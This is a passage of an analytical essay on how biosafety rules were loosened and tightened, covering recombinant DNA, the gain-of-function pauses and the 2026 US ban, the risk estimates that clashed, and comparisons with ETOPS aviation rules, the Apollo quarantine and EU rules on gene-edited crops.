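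NIH's own descriptions of the workshop support her claim. In 1979 Fredrickson wrote that infection experts considered it improbable that K-12 could become "an epidemic pathogen". By 1983 Talbot was describing a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen of any kind. Talbot's statement is much broader, and only Fredrickson's directly answers the question about epidemics.

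The timing helped the broader version spread. Sherwood Gorbach, who edited the workshop's proceedings, wrote to Fredrickson about it on 14 July 1977, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The proceedings did not appear until 1978, but by October 1977 one of the scientists who had called for the 1974 pause was citing the experts' agreement on K-12 in a letter opposing a bill in Congress.

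The people who assessed the danger often had a stake in the result. David Hogness of Stanford led the subcommittee that drafted the original rules while he was cloning fruit fly DNA himself, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Drug companies also wanted the rules changed. An article enclosed with Fornell's *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) reported their interest in *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce many antibiotics. The rules required P4 laboratories for that work, and none existed yet. Tests of the *E. coli* strain K-12 could not show whether work with *Streptomyces* was safe.

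In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Wright also compares the United States with Britain, where trade unions had seats on the committee that oversaw the research. British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, then moved closer to it as officials worried about international competition. She takes this as a sign that politics drove the change. She may be right, but scientists in both countries were also reading the same new evidence in those years, so the comparison doesn't show whether politics or the evidence was responsible.

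### Replies to Wright

Even if people had selfish reasons for wanting the rules relaxed, the evidence may still have been good. Commercial pressure cannot explain why χ1776 died out in germ-free mice, although it can explain why officials repeated the Falmouth finding so eagerly. Some of the most cautious people also changed their minds. After the 1974 letter, Roy Curtiss stopped some of his experiments and sent other biologists hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions in some areas. He later concluded that K-12 experiments were harmless and that NIH should ease the rules for them.

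The broadest reply was based on evolution. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, argued in The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* that bacteria already exchange genes across loose species boundaries. If new combinations have been arising in nature for a very long time, most of those made in a laboratory are unlikely to be both new and good at surviving. Others added that reactions much like those used in laboratories can join DNA from different species in nature. Davis knew that molecular biologists might dismiss his argument as "mere hand-waving", and he agreed that experience with recombinant organisms would eventually be a better guide.

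His argument answers the fear of an unstoppable new germ better than it answers Wright. Natural selection removes bacteria that waste energy on a useless protein, but it does not protect a technician who spills a litre of them. Bacteria that use a large share of their energy to make interferon also don't usually occur in nature.

The defenders also had a good point that the existing rules were inconsistent. Researchers had moved drug-resistance plasmids from *Staphylococcus aureus*, which can cause serious infections, into the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* without using recombinant DNA, so the NIH rules did not apply. If mixing genes across species was dangerous in itself, NIH should have restricted those experiments too. But someone worried about the danger could just as well cite this inconsistency to argue for wider rules.

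### Judging the decision by what people knew

Fredrickson thought that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore the fact that none of the feared accidents happened in the following 15 years. The decision to relax the rules should be judged the same way.

By that test, the first loosening was justified. In January 1979 NIH kept its list of prohibited experiments and still required containment for much of the work, so it did not need proof that everything was safe. For K-12, it had the survival tests, the Falmouth review and the discovery of introns, which all supported loosening the rules and had different weaknesses. For viral DNA, the published case relied mainly on the judgement of the virologists at Ascot, although the polyoma team included NIH scientists and officials may have seen the team's results early.

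NIH should have required more evidence about the health of laboratory workers. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment found that little was known about the health of people in the fermentation and vaccine industries, and NIH left each institution to decide whether to monitor its recombinant DNA staff. Some companies did more than NIH required. Eli Lilly, for example, kept employees taking antibiotics out of its recombinant DNA areas until five days after they finished the course. NIH could have required health monitoring as it lowered containment, which would have put little burden on researchers and tested for the hazard that Falmouth had not ruled out.

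The exemption of July 1981 was a bigger step. It was reasonable for K-12, since by then NIH also had the polyoma results and the hormone calculations. It was harder to defend for the few other hosts it covered, because the Office of Technology Assessment had noted only three months earlier that all the risk experiments involved a single genus of bacteria. People had long worked with some other microbes without trouble, which is some evidence of safety, but nobody had tested those microbes in the same way.

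Later research has mostly supported the finding on K-12 and shown why it should not extend to *E. coli* in general. *Dynamic Spread of Antibiotic Resistance Determinants by Conjugation* (2025) found that a strain of *E. coli* from a human gut colonised mice for longer than a laboratory strain did. In *Intestinal transgene delivery with native E. coli chassis allows persistent physiological changes* (2022), scientists added a gene to *E. coli* taken from the gut and put the bacteria back. The altered bacteria stayed and changed how the animals' bodies worked. People had feared roughly this from K-12 in the 1970s, though here the scientists intended it as a possible treatment.

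The evidence for the argument from natural gene exchange is more mixed. The 2022 team transferred a plasmid by direct cell contact into all ten human *E. coli* strains they tried, so bacteria do share genes readily. They seem much worse at picking up loose DNA in the gut. *Lack of detectable DNA uptake by transformation of selected recipients* (2010) reports that up to one *E. coli* cell in ten million took up a plasmid in laboratory broth. When the researchers added gut contents from germ-free rats, they detected no uptake, although they could have detected a rate of about two cells in a billion. Davis's reply therefore works better for genes that bacteria get from one another than for the animal genes that worried people most.

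## Why was gain-of-function research policy loosened and then tightened again?

Scientists and the US government have twice paused research that could make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Both times they later let it resume, mainly because officials had written new rules for reviewing the work. In July 2026 the government banned federal funding for the riskiest of this research without a new estimate of the risk. Supporters and critics of the research never agreed on how likely it was to cause a pandemic.

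Biologists could test many of their fears about recombinant DNA on a weak gut bacterium, but nobody can safely test whether an enhanced virus would spread among people. Much of the gain-of-function debate has therefore been about how often laboratories have accidents.

### What the dispute is about

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is routine. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) notes that biologists commonly alter genes in this way to learn what the genes do. The policy dispute concerns experiments that could help a pathogen spread, cause worse disease or evade immunity.

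The controversy began with H5N1 bird flu, which killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know which genetic changes might let it spread between people. In 2011 they reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Supporters hoped that health officials could watch for the same changes in wild viruses, but critics feared that an accident or a theft would start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to help prevent.

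### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first asked the two groups to hold back their papers. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that flu researchers from several countries agreed in early 2012 to stop the work for 60 days. The pause lasted until January 2013. A month later the US government published new rules for research on H5N1 and other pathogens, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

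The researchers paused their work to give governments time to discuss it, and they resumed once several governments had decided on their conditions for the research. Nobody measured the risk of an accident during that time, and the researchers never said what evidence would have kept the pause in place.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This time it had some new evidence. That summer the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had disclosed that its staff had sent out anthrax bacteria they believed were dead and a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but both showed that workers at a leading laboratory could send a dangerous germ out of containment without knowing it.

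### Two estimates 40 million times apart

The best-known estimate of the risk appeared that same autumn in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, multiplied the chance that someone in a laboratory becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. They took the first number from US government records for 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest containment level, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They used 5 to 60 percent for the chance of uncontrolled spread.

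The result was a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per laboratory per year of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis written for NIH, quotes this as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Multiplying the lowest probability by the lowest death toll gives 200 deaths, a tenth of the quoted minimum.

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same government records and calculated that his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Seven inputs account for the difference between the two calculations, a factor of about 40 million.

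| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory per year | 0.2 percent, from four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | Below 0.014 percent, from fewer than one viral infection in 70,000 worker-years, with ten workers | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | No separate reduction | Assumed | 10 times |
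| Vaccination of staff | No separate reduction | 65 percent effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No separate reduction | 80 percent effective | 5 times |
| Infected workers give off less virus | No separate reduction | Assumed | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No separate reduction | At most one contact instead of about 100 | 100 times |
| A ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | No separate reduction | Assumed | 2 times |

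Multiplied together, the factor of 10 and the two factors of 100 account for 100,000 of the 40 million. Fouchier had no direct measurement for any of them and acknowledged that the size of the first was unknown. He did have a case for some reduction, because his staff handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight boxes, whereas many BSL-3 laboratories use open-fronted cabinets. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should account for this, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how large the reduction should be.

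Lipsitch and Inglesby rejected most of the rest in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). They pointed out that finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 percent, close to the 0.2 percent they had used. They also objected to counting everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, because some of those people rarely go in. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which recorded the hours its staff worked at BSL-3, had three infections in 634,500 hours. That is about 1 percent per full-time worker per year, roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting figure.

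They argued that Fouchier had also counted drugs and vaccines twice, because many of the workers in the government records already had them. They estimated from clinical studies that the two together make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, far short of 100 times.

Their most important objection was that several of the protections depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If a tenth of infections go unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the risk at most tenfold, however strictly the laboratory enforces it. Antiviral treatment fails in the same cases, so multiplying the two reductions as if they were independent overstates the protection. If a sample leaves the building because someone believes it is harmless, as happened at the CDC, the people exposed may not have been vaccinated or warned.

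Fouchier's argument that the virus might be less dangerous in people than in ferrets was plausible, but it also weakened the case for his research. If mutations that help a virus spread among ferrets often do little in people, health officials who watch for those mutations will often focus on the wrong viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which only one in four such viruses is dangerous to people. The research would then carry a quarter of the risk, but three out of four warnings based on those mutations would be false.

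Other scientists later tested this input. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compared 240 estimates of flu transmission and found that spread among ferrets explained 66 percent of the variation in spread among people across flu subtypes, which makes ferrets a useful but imperfect guide. Fouchier had counted this input as only a factor of two, so settling it would barely narrow the gap.

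He also observed that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, or a chance of roughly 3 percent a year. By his figures, laboratories add no noticeable risk to that. But *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories working on bird flu viruses of this kind as of 2017. At the rates Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed, they would add between 0.14 and 1.4 percent a year, and the upper figure would raise the total risk by nearly half.

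### The Gryphon assessment

The government had promised to study the risks during the 2014 pause. NIH gave Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, a $1.1 million contract for the study, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The firm had eight months to assess accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. Klotz had less than a month to comment on the thousand-page report, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents.

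Gryphon's assessment did not settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics. Casagrande, its lead investigator, explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) that the assessment was comparative, estimating how much riskier a modified virus was than the natural one. Such a comparison can show that an experiment doubles the risk, but not whether the original risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

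NIH had also asked for the absolute risk. Two of Gryphon's scientists explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) that they could not supply it because too much basic information was missing. They had concluded that human error was the largest source of risk. They estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source of error rates measured in biological workplaces, a study of bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They borrowed the rest of their figures from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

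*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless uses Gryphon's report to estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in US research at 0.002 to 0.1 percent, or between once in 50,000 years and once in 1,000 years. That is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. But Gryphon's scientists thought the data were too poor to measure absolute risk, so the range is a rough illustration at best.

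The biosecurity board had these results when it wrote its advice. In NSABB (2016), its working group proposed extra review before funding for the small subset of studies likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Most other gain-of-function work could go ahead under existing rules. The board also recommended a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses.

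### Lifting the pause in 2017

The White House issued guidance based on this advice in January 2017. In December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review procedure called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), and NIH lifted the funding pause the same day. It required funding agencies to refer certain projects to a department committee. The committee asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.

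No finding about the danger had changed enough to explain the decision. Gryphon's relative estimates helped sort the more worrying experiments from the rest, which is a good reason to restrict fewer experiments, but they could not show that the remaining ones were safe enough to fund. The accident data were still missing, and Ritterson and Casagrande complained that the White House guidance did nothing about the database.

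The government was relying on the review for protection instead, so it needed evidence that the review worked. A committee could provide that evidence by publishing the reasons for its decisions, or by letting outsiders check whether the agencies had referred the right projects. P3CO had no track record when it replaced the pause, and it built very little of one afterwards.

By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects under P3CO. In 2019 Lipsitch and Inglesby had protested in the *Washington Post* that the government had approved two flu projects without publishing the reviews. Other critics thought the definition of a risky project was too narrow and objected that the agency paying for the research decided which projects to refer for review. The low number of reviews might mean that few scientists were proposing dangerous experiments, or that the procedure was missing them.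 Outsiders could not tell which, because they could not see the projects NIH had decided not to refer.

### The new rules of 2024 and 2025

The 2023 editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* describes the controversy over the flu experiments as one that "was never resolved". COVID-19 revived it. The pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan prompted the White House to announce a broader review policy in May 2024, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

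The pandemic was new evidence of the harm a highly transmissible virus can do to the world, but not of how often laboratories start outbreaks. It would have been evidence of both if investigators had traced the virus to a laboratory, but its origin remains in dispute. The bat viruses in the Wuhan studies were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss it. The participants supported its aims but found it so vague that some of those who would have to carry it out "literally don't know how to apply this". On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The government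 therefore dropped the 2024 policy before anyone could learn whether it worked better than P3CO.

The replacement took more than 14 months. In the meantime, 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

### The 2026 ban

On 28 July 2026 the White House released the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined by a test with two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

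- making an organism more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- helping it survive or spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated organism.

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding if a new independent board finds that it does not meet the definition. Researchers must assess their own projects and certify the result. If they fail to recognise or report banned work, they can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

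*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from lists of regulated pathogens to judging research by its possible consequences. One advantage is that the new approach can cover organisms nobody has made yet, which a list cannot include. For example, the ban covers "mirror" organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses.

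NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that some research is too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. There is a good argument for this, since the people who would die in a pandemic never agreed to the experiment and the promised benefits have been hard to demonstrate. Under P3CO, the agencies that funded the research also decided which projects needed scrutiny. The new board reviews projects for every agency and may audit up to a quarter of researchers' certifications that their work was not dangerous.

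Microbiologists mostly object to the breadth of the ban. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and better training instead. Gryphon found that most of the risk came from human error, which supports his case for training more than his case for safer facilities.

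The tuberculosis projects are the best evidence for the objection. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so a laboratory accident is unlikely to start a sudden pandemic. Scientists also complained that officials had halted some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

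Lipsitch, who had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, thought officials could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The text supports both readings because it describes the ban as absolute, but a footnote requires officials to weigh a study's contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm.

The ban also leaves much of the danger unaddressed because it applies only to federal funding. It encourages other countries and private funders to stop, but it cannot make them. Participants in the 2024 workshop had already worried that strict federal rules would push research into places with weaker oversight. If a banned experiment moves to a less careful laboratory, the ban may increase the risk of an accident. Nobody has measured how often experiments move this way.

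### Did the tightening rest on better evidence?

The 2026 policy contains no estimate of how likely an accident is and no comparison of the lives a ban might save with the cures it might delay. It is based on no more measurement than the 2017 decision was.

The two decisions were still not equally weak, because there were reasonable grounds for concern. Scientists had made a dangerous flu virus spread between mammals, and laboratories had repeatedly lost control of dangerous germs. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. A government could reasonably refuse to fund the few experiments most likely to create a pandemic virus, even without knowing whether Fouchier or his critics were closer to the truth.

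But the 2026 policy is broader than those grounds support. The evidence about flu viruses does not justify stopping tuberculosis research. The policy also sets no condition for ending the ban and does little to gather evidence that could justify ending it. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years and consider new risks and implementation problems, but it does not have to consider whether the old risks have turned out smaller than feared.

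According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension that began in 2025 ends once agencies have published their guidance and set up the review board. Suspended projects can then go through review. This condition is procedural, as it was in 2017, when suspended projects were also released once a committee was created.

### Which accident data would narrow the dispute?

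Much of the disagreement is about things researchers could measure without doing dangerous experiments. Fouchier and his critics differ by a factor of about 2,000 on how often a laboratory worker becomes infected, and by a further factor of 20,000 on how likely that infection is to spread.

Settling the infection rate requires counting both infections and hours worked. Ritterson and Casagrande found that the United States had no comprehensive record of accidents in high-containment laboratories and did not know how many such laboratories it had. Recording infections and hours for each type of pathogen, by containment level and equipment, would show whether sealed cabinets cut infections tenfold.

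Waiting for infections in the flu laboratories alone would take too long. Even at the 0.2 percent rate, 14 laboratories would have about one infection every 36 years. Near misses, such as a torn glove or a spill that infects nobody, are much more common and often begin with the same mistakes. Researchers could also record how often trained staff make errors in routine work with harmless microbes, to replace some of the figures that Gryphon had to borrow.

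Regular testing of workers would find infections that nobody noticed, which matters because quarantine and early treatment only help when someone knows about the exposure. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* describes blood tests on workers who might have been exposed to an old pandemic flu strain. None showed evidence of infection, but the group was small, and the investigators concluded that the risk of catching flu in a laboratory was unknown and called for a much larger study.

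These data could not show how well a virus that does not yet exist would spread among people, or how many it would kill. But they could rule out some of the estimates now in circulation, at little cost. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year, about a tenth of 1 percent of the infectious disease institute's budget.

In August 2026, NIH published a draft biosafety policy to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines (NIH, 2026). The existing guidelines require laboratories to report exposures only in research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend the rules to natural pathogens and require institutions to report every incident at the two highest containment levels on a standard form. It applies only to institutions with NIH support, so accidents in purely private laboratories would still go uncounted.

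## What do aviation, the Apollo quarantine and gene-edited crops add?

Nobody has good counts of accidents in flu laboratories, but airlines have long counted engine failures. From 1985 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used those counts to let twin-engine airliners fly further from an airport. NASA stopped quarantining Moon crews mainly because it had found no living organisms. The European Union has exempted some gene-edited plants from its rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) because it considers them equivalent to plants that breeders already produce.

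### Twin-engine airliners

The FAA used to keep twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, so that a plane that lost one engine could land before it lost the other. The time is calculated using the plane's slower speed on one engine in still air, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). The limit dated from the age of piston engines, which failed far more often than jet engines.

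In 1985 the FAA began granting exceptions under a programme called ETOPS, according to a proposal it published in 2003. It first allowed twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes. An airline normally needed about a year of flying under the 120-minute limit before it could use the 180-minute one.

The main test is how often engines shut down in flight. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, the world fleet of a given aircraft and engine must first build up 250,000 engine-hours. For 120 minutes, the fleet may have no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. Once airlines have made the repairs and changes the FAA requires, the rate must stay at or below 0.02, according to CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulations. The limit is also 0.02 for 180 minutes, and 0.01 for most aircraft that fly further.

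These rates give the chance of losing both engines, if failures are independent. Suppose a flight lasts eight hours, which makes 16 engine-hours. At the 180-minute rate:

- The chance that one engine stops is 16 × 0.02 / 1,000, or about 1 in 3,100.
- The other engine must then run for up to three hours. The chance that it stops too is 3 × 0.02 / 1,000, or about 1 in 17,000.
- Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 52 million flights.

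| Time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 120 minutes, after the required changes | 0.02 | 1 in 78 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 156 million |

The true chance under this assumption is lower, because a plane spends only part of an ocean crossing at its greatest distance from an airport. The risk rises in proportion to the diversion time but with the square of the shutdown rate. A flight 180 minutes from an airport at the stricter rate therefore has about a quarter of the risk of one 120 minutes away at the looser rate.

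Fleets also did better than the rules required. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that twin-engine aircraft had reached an engine shutdown rate of about 0.01 in service, or one shutdown in roughly 6,200 eight-hour flights.

But engines on the same plane do not always fail independently, because they share fuel, weather and often mechanics. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost all three engines near Miami because mechanics had left the same oil seals out of each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed. In 2001 a twin-engine Air Transat jet leaked fuel over the Atlantic, lost both engines and glided to the Azores.

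Even rare shared causes can account for most of the risk of losing both engines. At the 180-minute rate, if one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both would be about 1 in 3 million flights, 17 times the chance from independent failures. Making each engine more reliable would not help much unless it also removed the shared causes.

The rules therefore do more than set a shutdown rate. Airlines must avoid doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they cannot, they must use different mechanics or have a second person supervise, and then test the work. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) also covers running out of fuel, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure. Extra engines do not protect against these dangers, and passenger planes with three or four engines now also need FAA approval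 to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

In the ETOPS case, the old restriction did not block the evidence needed to relax it, an advantage that most of the biological cases lacked. Airlines could run the same engines on routes close to airports, where a single shutdown usually ended in a safe landing. In 250,000 engine-hours, an engine type at the 0.05 limit would shut down 12 or 13 times, and one at the 0.02 limit five times. This was probably enough to reveal an unreliable engine, though five shutdowns give only a rough estimate of the rate.

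The FAA can accept less service experience if a manufacturer compensates in other ways. In 1995 it approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes before the plane had carried passengers, based on its design and extensive testing. That was a larger step than extending the limit for a plane with years of service, because engineers can only test for the failures they think of.

### The Apollo quarantine

Before 1969 nobody had examined a piece of the Moon, and some scientists feared that lunar material might carry microbes harmful to life on Earth. NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to isolate the astronauts, their equipment and the rocks. The crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 each spent about three weeks in quarantine. NASA dropped the quarantine requirement before Apollo 15.

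Doctors watched the astronauts for illness while biologists exposed germ-free mice, quail, fish, shrimp, insects and many kinds of plants to lunar material and tried to grow microbes from it. They found no lunar organism and no sign of an infection from the Moon.

The Apollo quarantine tests could detect an organism that grew on laboratory food or quickly made an Earth species ill. They were much less likely to find one that was rare, slow or dependent on conditions the laboratory did not provide. If one gram of lunar soil in 100 contained a living microbe, biologists who tested 100 separate grams would still miss it 37 percent of the time, even with a perfect test. A reader commenting on *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* wondered what harmful life the tests could have found at all.

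Apollo's biologists also could not check their tests against a real lunar microbe. Unlike the polyoma researchers, they had no faint positive result to prove that their tests were sensitive enough. They could show that their methods detected Earth microbes, but a lunar one might have behaved quite differently.

The chemistry of the rocks was better evidence because it did not depend on guessing which animal a lunar microbe might infect. The rocks contained almost no water and very little carbon, so the Moon's surface looked hostile to any life resembling our own. Apollo 14 also brought back material from hilly ground, unlike the lava plains where the first two crews had landed, which made it less likely that NASA had sampled the wrong place.

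The quarantine worked badly. Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, searched the archives and published his findings in the journal *Isis* in 2023. IFLScience's *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* recounts that the Apollo 11 capsule vented air on its way down and that its crew opened it in the Pacific. Fast Company Middle East quotes Degroot's finding of "numerous containment breaches" inside the laboratory, which would probably have exposed life on Earth to lunar microbes if there had been any.

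NASA made some of these compromises because it had to protect the astronauts as well as the planet, and to meet President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline. The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) pointed out that neither pressure would apply to an uncrewed mission that brought rocks from Mars.

Degroot concluded that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The absence of an outbreak is no evidence that the containment worked. The leaks make it slightly better evidence that the lunar material was harmless, because some of that material probably reached the outside world. If the laboratory had been perfectly sealed, the lack of disease outside would have been no evidence about the danger. Even with the leaks, the absence of an outbreak only counts against organisms that would have spread and caused noticeable harm fairly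 soon.

Ending the Apollo quarantine was reasonable, because by 1971 NASA had chemical evidence against life on the Moon and negative tests from three landings. The quarantine would also have given little protection if that evidence had been wrong. But officials planning a return from Mars should not count Apollo as a successful trial of containment. Mars once had liquid water on its surface, so the chemical case against life is weaker there than it was for the Moon.

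### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

Since 2001, EU law has required a risk assessment and official approval before anyone releases or sells a GMO. It exempts plants produced by random mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause mutations and then select useful plants. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer mutagenesis methods, such as gene editing, which changes DNA at chosen places.

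The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) reversed much of that ruling's effect. It exempts "category 1" plants from the GMO rules because they could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, and so should pose comparable risks. A plant with a gene from a species it cannot be crossed with does not qualify.

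This is an argument by equivalence, which treats a new thing as safe enough because it resembles something people already accept. Although it doesn't require a long record for the new plants themselves, it does require evidence that they resemble accepted plants in every way that could make them dangerous.

To qualify, a plant must meet limits on its genetic changes:

- Each new or substituted stretch of DNA may be up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) long, while deletions may be any length.
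- These changes may number no more than three in any one protein-coding sequence, not counting introns.
- Breeders may insert longer stretches from plants they could cross with the crop, provided this does not interrupt an existing gene or produces a combination already found in those plants.
- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so it may have up to 120.

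Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide cannot be category 1. These plants, and other gene-edited plants outside the category 1 limits, stay under the GMO rules but have a more flexible risk assessment.

#### Is equivalence a good measure of risk?

France's food and environmental safety agency, ANSES (2024), objected to the criteria in the original 2023 proposal because the risk from a plant does not rise in proportion to the number or length of its mutations. A small change can alter an important gene, while a large one elsewhere may have no effect. ANSES also found the limit of 20 changes poorly justified and wanted the Commission to consider whether conventional breeding could realistically produce a given combination of changes.

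The European Parliament asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to respond. Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, agreed that a mutation's effect cannot be judged from its size, but noted that this is equally true in conventional breeding. They found large deletions in ordinary crops too. By their estimate, a maize plant acquires 20 to 30 spontaneous mutations per generation, and random mutagenesis produces 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. They called the limit of 20 conservative but acknowledged that choosing it was a policy decision.

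The figure for maize matches only the top of the cited range of natural mutation rates, which spans a factor of 100. The comparison with random mutagenesis is stronger, because breeders have used mutagenesis for decades and it causes far more mutations than gene editing. But both comparisons are based only on the number of changes, even though gene edits are chosen and the other mutations are random.

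At the highest rate cited, a particular nucleotide mutates about once in 100 million generations. If mutations are independent, two particular nucleotides would mutate together about once in 10,000 trillion generations. Breeders can greatly improve those odds by finding useful mutations in different plants and crossing the plants, but they still can't assemble any set they like. *Combining AI and new genomic techniques to ‘fine-tune’ plants* argues that nearly all plants designed with AI and gene editing in this way would have counted as category 1 under the proposal.

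In *Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?*, Bohle, Schneider and colleagues (2024), who work for Germany's nature conservation agency, describe a patented design for maize. Developers would change 20 nucleotides in one of the plant's own genes so that it makes a small RNA that shuts down an essential gene in the European corn borer, an insect pest. The RNA might harm other insects too. The maize would have passed as category 1 under the proposal. The final law excludes "known" insecticidal substances, but lawyers could argue over whether that covers a newly designed RNA.

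Bohle and colleagues also applied the proposed criteria to 85 gene-edited plants in development and found that 94 percent would be exempt from risk assessment. Seven of the exempt plants were herbicide-resistant, and the final law does not exempt such plants. Without those seven, about 86 percent of the 85 plants would still be exempt.

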